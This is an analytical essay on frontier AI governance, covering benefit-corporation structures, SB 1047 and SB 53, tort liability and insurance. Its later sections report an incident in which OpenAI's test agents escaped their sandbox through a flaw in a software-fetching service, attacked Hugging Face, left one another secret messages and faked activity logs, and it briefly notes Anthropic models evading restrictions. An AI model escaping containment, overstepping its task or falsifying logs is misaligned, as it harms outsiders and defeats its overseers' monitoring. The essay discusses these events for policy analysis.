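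Some scholars think the form is nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects directors who consider outsiders. But under it, directors can't excuse their conduct by claiming, as Shkreli did, that the law made them put money first.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its May 2024 charter gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect three of five directors once the company had raised enough money. The Trust's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Because investors elect only a minority of the board, directors can refuse to release a profitable model without expecting investors to vote them out.

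The trust has weaknesses of its own. Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, only the company and certain long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. These shareholders might sue trustees for costing them money, but probably not for allowing something dangerous and profitable.

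OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created for-profit subsidiaries to raise money. In October 2025, it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained several commitments in return for not opposing the change. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model.

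OpenAI's directors therefore have a stricter obligation than directors of an ordinary benefit corporation, who may weigh safety against money. But OpenAI's directors first have to recognise that a decision concerns safety. When the arrangement began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

Legal power may also be of little use in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no shareholders to satisfy, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft offered them all jobs. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the reversal to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and whom the company can't do without. OpenAI's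 valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, reaching the higher figure by February 2024, which made many employees' shares very valuable. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had said that losing it would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had protected their boards from shareholders when they needed to protect them from superstakeholders.

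The chapter presents its account of the motives as speculation. Employees may have trusted Altman, or resented a decision the board barely explained. Still, anyone who gives a board the power to put safety first should ask whether staff and suppliers would let it use that power.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry that such boards may be too powerful. In the abstract, reprinted by LexBlog, they complain that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They know of only one precedent, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's under its former owner Unilever. They think its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

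This is a serious criticism of the design, but it doesn't support the complaint about other people's money. OpenAI advised early investors in its for-profit arm to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", and Anthropic's investors could read its charter. People who buy shares on those terms have little ground to object when the directors follow them.

### Who elected the executives?

Friedman's second objection is that an executive who spends company money on social causes is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which in a democracy is the job of elected officials. He replies to people who say some problems are too urgent to wait for legislation that they have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and now want to get their way undemocratically.

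Friedman's three examples are an executive who holds down prices to fight inflation, one who hires the long-term unemployed over better-qualified workers to reduce poverty, and one who cuts pollution further than the law requires. The first two are using the company to pursue a social goal they have chosen. The third may only be stopping the company's smoke from entering other people's lungs. An executive needs no public mandate to do that, and letting the smoke continue is, if anything, more of a decision on the neighbours' behalf than stopping it.

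Ben & Jerry's is a clear example of a company choosing a social goal. In 2021, it announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. The company was taking a position on a political conflict rather than correcting a harm caused by its ice cream.

With AI, the two kinds of decision can be hard to separate. A developer that seals its test environment is only containing a danger it created. If it builds a model that is good at hacking and gives it to some hospitals and governments but not others, it is deciding who gets protection first. A mission to benefit all of humanity could justify almost any decision about how society should change. The democratic objection is therefore stronger against the broad purposes in AI companies' charters than against a narrow duty not to endanger outsiders.

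It also counts against companies that make rules for others. In *Accountable to Whom?* (2018), Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty criticise proposals to give companies a policymaking role in the bodies that set social and environmental standards. They argue that companies should answer to the public's reasoning about what is acceptable, whereas these proposals would let companies hold others to account. Hussain and Moriarty would let only politically oriented nongovernmental organisations make policy in these bodies.

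A developer that delays its own model doesn't make rules for anyone else. But if the leading developers agreed on how fast AI should advance, they would be settling a question that affects everyone, which is a reason to seek a government's approval for any such agreement. Strine (2025), writing after he had left the bench, assigns external regulation the main role in balancing AI's benefits against its risks, and warns against letting corporations undermine it. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, observes that Elon Musk and Altman took their quarrel over how to build AI to court, as a dispute about corporate control and charitable purpose, rather than to Congress or the public.

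### A bill the governor vetoed

Events in California in 2024 tested Friedman's reply about persuading the majority. Both houses of the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take safety precautions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. If a refusal to legislate counts as permission, developers could say that California had considered these precautions and decided they weren't necessary.

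According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later and narrower bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety and security protocols before training a model and to be able to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency to oversee developers.

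Newsom's veto message gave several reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security.
- It applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic uses, without asking whether anyone was using the model in a risky setting.
- It might hold back innovation that benefits the public.
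- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

Newsom's complaint about smaller models doesn't help the developer of a large one, since it implies that the bill should have covered more. His complaint about basic uses has more substance, because a developer could fairly cite it against an expensive safeguard for a model that only sorts invoices. His worry about innovation would matter if the lost benefits outweighed the harm prevented, but he didn't claim that they did or estimate the lost benefits.

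Newsom rejected one way of requiring precautions, but he didn't call the existing conduct acceptable. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then convened a group of experts to work out a better approach. The legislature that permitted the airport's night flights, by contrast, had judged the noise acceptable.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a legitimate use of his power, so nobody had a legal obligation to follow the bill. But the veto only left the law as it was, and didn't release developers from a moral duty to be able to shut down their own models. None of Newsom's reasons for the veto count against that duty. Several large developers had also opposed the bill, and a company that helps defeat a rule is in a poor position to cite that defeat as the public's verdict. And California's governor couldn't have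 given permission on behalf of people in Ohio or Nigeria, who would also be in danger if a model helped someone start a pandemic.

### When people disagree about the risk

The veto reflected a real disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The committee's analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report on the resulting dilemma: precautions based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but by the time the evidence is strong, it may be too late for them to work.

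How much the disagreement matters depends on what a precaution costs. Suppose that releasing a model might cause a disaster costing $10 billion, and that $5 million of tests would cut the chance of that disaster by a tenth. The tests are worth their cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can therefore agree that the developer should run them. A delay that costs $500 million and cuts the risk by the same tenth is worth it only if the chance of disaster is above 50%, and few people would put it that high.

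Disagreement therefore weakens the case for the most expensive precautions more than the case for cheap ones. It doesn't entitle a developer to assume the lowest estimate. If half the experts say 2% and the other half say 0.01%, and the developer has no reason to trust one half more than the other, it should use an estimate of about 1%. That is twice the level at which the tests are worth running. If the tests would also show which half is right, there is even more reason to run them.

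Delay can also do harm, since people may die waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to discover. This is a good reason to weigh that harm honestly and, where it would be very large, to want an elected government to decide. But legislators who think a developer is too cautious can still offer it money or legal protection to go ahead, whereas they can't undo a catastrophe. A developer whose own staff put the risk at 5% also can't justify skipping the tests by citing outsiders who put it at 0.01%, particularly if those outsiders haven't seen the same evidence.

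## How much of frontier AI's risk falls on outsiders?

The factory owner had a duty because her neighbours bore the harm from her smoke and she did not. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying frontier AI systems likewise creates risks that developers do not bear, such as a system helping terrorists build a bioweapon. This is too simple, since developers bear some of the risk, and how much depends on who gets hurt and how badly.

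### Users can leave

Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented for a passenger. The passenger had a contract with the airline and could fly with another one next time. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google, alleging that Google's AI search summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Wolf River blames the error for $25 million of lost sales in 2024. It couldn't have protected itself by changing search engines, because its customers were the ones searching.

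In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil argues that the difference between harm to users and harm to outsiders matters for safety, because only users can put pressure on a developer by switching to a competitor. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They make businesses reluctant to use AI for important work, so a developer that eliminated them would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

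Users put less pressure on firms when they can't see the harm. A business may be unable to judge a complex model that keeps changing, and a person whose delusions a chatbot reinforces may be its most loyal customer. But the case for a duty is clearest when the people harmed never used the product.

### Criminals, escaped agents and disasters

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe three ways in which a developer could injure such people. In one, a criminal uses a released model to write a computer worm, which he couldn't have done if the developer had fitted reasonable safeguards. The developer has collected its fee, and strangers pay for the damage. The criminal is the main wrongdoer, but the missing safeguards contributed to the harm, so some of the cost belongs to the developer's decision to release the model.

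In another case, a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the remaining case, researchers ask a model to write a worm as a test, and the worm escapes and spreads to millions of machines. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Here the developer chose the task, ran the model and built the barrier that failed, so there is no customer to blame.

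Any of these could in principle end in a disaster. For scale, Ben Gil Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil writes that he believes most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Nobody has measured this, but a small probability of such a catastrophe is enough to make it true. A 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss has the same expected cost as a hundred certain accidents costing $10 million each.

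### Why the courts may not send the bill back

US law already requires developers to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. If victims could always sue and collect, much of the externality would disappear. But a victim first has to prove what caused her injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which developer's.

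The criminal's part in the harm also complicates her case. Courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's wrongdoing was unforeseeable. Developers have publicly warned about misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. Even so, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and states could differ about AI in the same way. Nuclear law is stricter. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) notes that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and recommends a similar principle for AI.

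When no human has committed a crime, the victims of an AI agent's actions may be unable to show that anyone was at fault. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user may have been careful, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would have been wrongful in a human and no user or intermediary intended or could have foreseen it.

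Shavell noted that negligence law also does little to limit risky activities that people carry out carefully. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was drunk or speeding, not whether his trip was worth the danger. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built so capable a system when nobody knew how to make it safe.

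Courts would not hold a firm liable for some of the harms it contributes to. In Weil's hypothetical, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases something dangerous. No court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm.

### More harm than a company can pay for

Suppose that victims always win in court. A developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society. But the developer can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it expects to save $400 million by skipping the precaution.

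The company also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. Spending $10 million to limit the damage to $200 billion would reduce the expected harm by $800 million, but the disaster would bankrupt the company either way. An article in the magazine Noema makes the same point about a developer whose system kills a million people.

The table shows how much of a 0.1% risk two developers would bear. It overstates both shares, because a company's value would probably collapse in a disaster it caused, leaving less to pay for the harm.

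| Damage | Expected harm | Borne by a developer worth $100 billion | Borne by a developer worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $16 trillion | $16 billion | $100 million | $2 billion |

Trout examined whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, which he considered roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he found it extremely unlikely that such a bill would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, whose net assets he put in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't pay. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money from investors, unless the disaster scared them away. Trout had expected the industry's main problem to be inability to pay, and was surprised to conclude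 that competition and overconfidence probably mattered more.

The leading startups have since become much richer. Anthropic's IPO could be the largest ever, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This added wealth strengthens Trout's conclusion about a $20 billion accident. But that conclusion doesn't apply to the disasters in the table's lower rows, which are the ones Weil and Ben Gil Friedman have in mind.

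### Punishing the near miss

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

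This sum is right only if such a lawsuit was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can correct for this. A victim's punitive damages are

*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub>/E<sub>A</sub>)*

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, *C<sub>P</sub>* is the victim's own loss, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction gives more weight to injuries whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely. If the drug trial had a one in ten chance of going wrong, *C<sub>T</sub>* would be $1 million instead of $10 million, and the victims would together receive $20 billion.

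The correction works only if the developer can pay the damages after a near miss. The developer in the $1 trillion example creates $1 billion of expected harm. If its chance of a near miss is 10%, the damages should be $10 billion. If the chance is below 1%, they should exceed the developer's entire worth of $100 billion, which makes it judgment-proof again. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly when a catastrophe is unlikely to give any warning. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but a system that behaved well until it could do serious damage would give no warning.

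The law would have to change too. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are many times the victim's loss. The award in the drug trial is 200 times the loss. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil answers that regulators face the same problem with less information, because they have to act before anything goes wrong. His answer is weaker than it seems, because his own formula requires the estimate a reasonable person would have made before the accident.

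### Making rivals or insurers pay

Under Ben Gil Friedman's proposal, a developer's rivals would pay for any damage it couldn't cover. If five developers were worth $100 billion each, the money available after a $1 trillion disaster would rise from $100 billion to $500 billion. If one of them had a 0.1% chance of causing that disaster, the industry's expected loss would rise from $100 million to $500 million.

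The developer that creates the risk still expects to lose only $100 million, so it will reject the $500 million precaution unless the other four contribute at least $400 million, their entire combined expected loss. The proposal depends on rivals being able to inspect one another and make such deals and, as Friedman acknowledges, on courts finding the first developer liable.

Friedman's formula for each rival's share would use measures such as computing power and revenue. These figures are easy to check, but a developer can't lower them by being more careful. He also considers moral hazard, the danger that companies will take more risks if others have to pay. Making the guilty developer exhaust its own assets first would largely prevent that, though he worries that its staff and technology might go to someone less scrupulous if it went bankrupt.

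Since 1975, US nuclear operators have had to help pay for one another's large accidents, but the payments are due only after one happens. Trout observes that the operators formed an effective body to police themselves only after Three Mile Island in 1979, which suggests that the prospect of having to pay later may not be enough to make firms do so.

He would instead make the few leading developers insure against specified catastrophes in advance, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. Compulsory insurance can help because premiums make a company pay for a risk every year, whether or not the disaster comes. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would bar them from using insurance subsidiaries of their own. (He works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund his research.)

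Premiums alone would do little in the $1 trillion case. The fair price of $2 billion of cover against a 0.1% risk is $2 million a year, only 0.2% of the $1 billion of expected harm. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions. Insurers can provide this kind of oversight. For example, the main US nuclear liability insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the findings. But it was already insuring the operators of Three Mile Island when the reactor there melted down.

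Firms may also be unable to buy the cover. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reported that the reinsurer Munich Re offered at most $50 million against errors by AI models. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, in the National Law Review, quotes Anthropic telling prospective shareholders that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity for a catastrophic incident. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They worry instead about a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once.

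Weil's proposal works only if there is a warning and the defendant is solvent, Friedman's only if rivals can police one another, and Trout's only if an insurer is willing to sell the policy. Combining them would address some of these weaknesses, and Weil himself supports compulsory insurance. But none of the proposals would make developers bear the full cost of a $16 trillion disaster.

### Founders, investors and reputation

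A company's balance sheet leaves out the risk to its employees' own lives, but they still care about it. An engineered pandemic would kill AI researchers and their families too. If each of a developer's 5,000 employees would pay $10,000 to avoid a 0.1% chance of dying, they would pay $50 million in total, which is a real reason for care. Each employee bears as much of the risk as anyone else, but they are a tiny fraction of the people exposed. If 8 billion people faced the same risk and would each pay only $100 to avoid it, they would pay $800 billion in total.

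They may also expect to gain far more than other people if the work succeeds, or think the danger is smaller. Trout argues that the developer willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risks. But low estimates can't be the whole explanation. Friedman reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and his company still builds frontier models. He may believe the world is safer with Anthropic competing, but his case shows that fear for one's own safety doesn't reliably stop people from building these models.

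Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that mainly fears being ruined by a lawsuit may take more care than is efficient, because its owners would lose all their future profits. A firm that mainly fears running out of money takes too little care. Trout thinks a startup that is spending heavily to keep up with its rivals is more likely to be the second kind of firm.

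Customers and investors may punish an accident even when no court does. But when one company's accident hurts a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did, the company bears only part of the harm from lost trust, so it still has too little reason to prevent the accident. Investors don't seem very alarmed so far. Anthropic disclosed that models had evaded restrictions and given themselves permissions they didn't have, and its share sale still reportedly drew orders for six times the shares available. Investors may have judged that these incidents would cost Anthropic little, and they could be right even if the risk to everyone else is large.

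These forces probably work well against moderate accidents that people can trace to one company, but they work less well against rare disasters, where the harm far exceeds anything the company or its staff could lose.

### Benefits that developers don't collect

AI can also benefit people who never pay for it. If a model helps discover a drug, the developer may earn a few thousand dollars in fees while patients gain years of life. One might think society should accept some risk from the developer in return.

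Weil replies that this makes sense only if charging for the risks would sacrifice more in benefits than it prevented in harm, and if governments had no better way to reward the benefits. Governments do have a better way, which is to give grants, tax credits or prizes to the kinds of research that produce those benefits. Letting every developer endanger outsiders without charge would reward a company that makes video filters as much as one that looks for cures.

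Suppose the developer's model also brings $3 billion of benefits to people who don't pay for it. If the $500 million precaution leaves those benefits intact, they are no reason to skip it. But if the $1 billion risk could be removed only by a delay that lost $2 billion of benefits, going ahead would be more efficient. Such benefits are therefore a much stronger argument against stopping or delaying than against safeguards. Even then, someone who believes in a right not to be endangered may object that the people who benefit are not the people who would die.

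### When nobody agrees on the probability

One advantage of liability, according to Weil, is that nobody has to agree on the risk beforehand, since ordinary damages depend on the harm that occurs. A developer has to decide on precautions before any harm occurs, but it can tell who would suffer from a disaster without knowing how likely the disaster is. If a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt a developer worth $100 billion, at least 90% of the loss would fall on others, whether the chance is 1% or 0.001%.

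The probability does affect how much the developer should spend. The $500 million precaution is worth its cost to society if the chance of the disaster is above 0.05%. A developer that considers only its own $100 billion will take the precaution only if the chance is above 0.5%. Between those figures, the developer has a duty that its own interests don't support. If it expected to escape half of the lawsuits, the upper figure would rise to 1%.

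Disagreement about the probability matters less when precautions are cheap. If informed estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, a developer that won't spend $50 million to remove the risk is doing too little even at the lowest estimate.

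## What does the law require of frontier developers, and where does it stop?

How much a developer owes beyond the law depends on what the law requires. As of December 2026, the most detailed binding rules for frontier developers come from California and the European Union. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's.

### California's law and its relatives

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) is the narrower law that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Many of its requirements apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

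A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it looks for catastrophic risks, decides on safeguards, protects the weights of unreleased models and handles the risks of internal deployment. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger.

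A large developer must also comply with its own framework. SB 53 doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk or specify which safeguards are good enough, so this is the closest it comes to requiring a particular precaution. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to have outside testing done before every release, and another promises only to consider it. If both skip the tests, only the first has broken the law, even if their models are equally dangerous. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

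The legislature wrote in its findings that SB 53 should create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. It did not claim that the act's requirements were enough, and the act leaves duties under other laws in place. So a developer that has met every requirement of SB 53 can't say that California examined the rest of its conduct and found it acceptable. In the earlier example, the legislature had done that for the airport's night flights.

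New York's RAISE Act is similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that it would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and would create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) says the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, although WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers had to register starting in November. Illinois's SB 315 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three states define "critical safety incident" identically, so any weakness in California's definition is also in the other two.

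The EU AI Act requires more, and its strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that offer such models in the EU must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how to comply, including when to bring in independent evaluators, but companies that don't sign it are still bound by the duties in the Act.

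| | Who must comply | Deadline for reporting incidents | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
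| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, 600 times California's. Whether either fine deters developers also depends on their chance of being caught. Frontier developers below California's revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't.

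### Washington's part

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). A company that did nothing after signing would break its promise, but the accord gives nobody a right to sue.

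Mission Local (2026) reported in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Members of Congress have proposed bills, including the FRONTIER Act. A federal statute could preempt, or displace, the state laws, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

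If Congress displaced SB 53, a developer could fairly cite the new law to define what it owes outsiders only if Congress had weighed the dangers and chosen a set of precautions. If Congress had merely stopped the states from acting, the developer would owe outsiders as much as before.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

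KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the sandbox's only route to the open internet was through an internal service that fetched software from public repositories. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service, gained higher privileges, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers and broke into its systems, using stolen credentials among other methods. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

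California's later complaint alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

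This is about as clear a case of harm to outsiders as frontier AI has produced. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this test and had no say in how the test was designed, but it had to deal with the break-in.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the state?

SB 53 requires a report only if an event counts as a critical safety incident, and its definition has four parts.

One part covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. It doesn't apply to Hugging Face because nobody was physically hurt there. Oddly, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most dangerous model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part until somebody was killed or injured.

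Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The statute sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's agents did the kinds of things the statute lists under catastrophic risk, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading a developer's control, but the damage was far below that threshold. Even a much worse attack might not qualify if most of the loss came from a falling share price, because SB 53 doesn't count lost equity as property damage.

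A developer must report losing control of a model if the loss causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time, but nobody was hurt.

Deception is the only part of the definition that doesn't require harm. A model's behaviour counts if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in doing so shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED omits deception when it describes the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

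In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public account showed that they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on the attack. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, probably to mislead whoever read them.

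The statute's exemption for evaluations probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test. It applies only to evaluations designed to draw out the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled environment. The wording fits Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading better than KQED's, which treats the test as exempt.

They consider the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. The attack did limited monetary damage, and nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes some disaster slightly more likely. But the statute's test is what an incident demonstrates, not how much damage it did. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company also described it as evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls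 and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". A company that says this in public will struggle to tell the state that it learned nothing new about its models. It could still argue that the danger it discovered was far from one that kills 50 people.

The state sided with the company. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He said this about two weeks before METR published its findings about the logs, and his view doesn't bind a court. But a developer would understandably rely on the view of the office that receives the reports.

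A mandatory report might not have revealed much. Under SB 53, a developer must report the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state won't begin publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027. The public therefore learned more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than it would have from a compulsory report. Even so, a group of 15 states demanded more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

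The weak reporting rule matters most when a developer would prefer to say nothing. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed its break-in, so silence would have been risky for OpenAI once it knew that its own agents were responsible. If agents escape and cause damage that no victim notices, their developer has much less reason to disclose it.

### What the European rules would say

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

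- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The attack on Hugging Face might qualify if it exposed personal data, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. When OpenAI first disclosed its role, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers such attacks more directly and calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

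But the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and it generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. Under one of the Act's introductory recitals, the duties don't apply to a model used only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. This suggests that some internal uses could bring an unreleased model under the Act, and an attack on another company may well affect people's rights. A recital can guide how a law is interpreted but can't create a duty by itself, so it remains unclear whether internal use can trigger the duties.

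OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June but had never released the more capable model. If the preview was available in Europe, the reporting duty could apply to GPT-5.6 and not to the model that was probably more dangerous. Whether OpenAI had to tell European regulators about the attack might then depend on which model did the hacking. The European Commission also couldn't fine anyone at the time of the attack, because its power to do so began about three weeks later, on August 2.

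### Repairing the definition

Arnold and Llerena think developers have to know too much about an incident before the state laws require them to report it. A developer must first know that the incident involved deception and showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but the purpose of a report is to establish such facts. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report stolen models and losses of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected dangerous capabilities and security failures. They would also give agencies the power to investigate and to refine the rules as they learn more.

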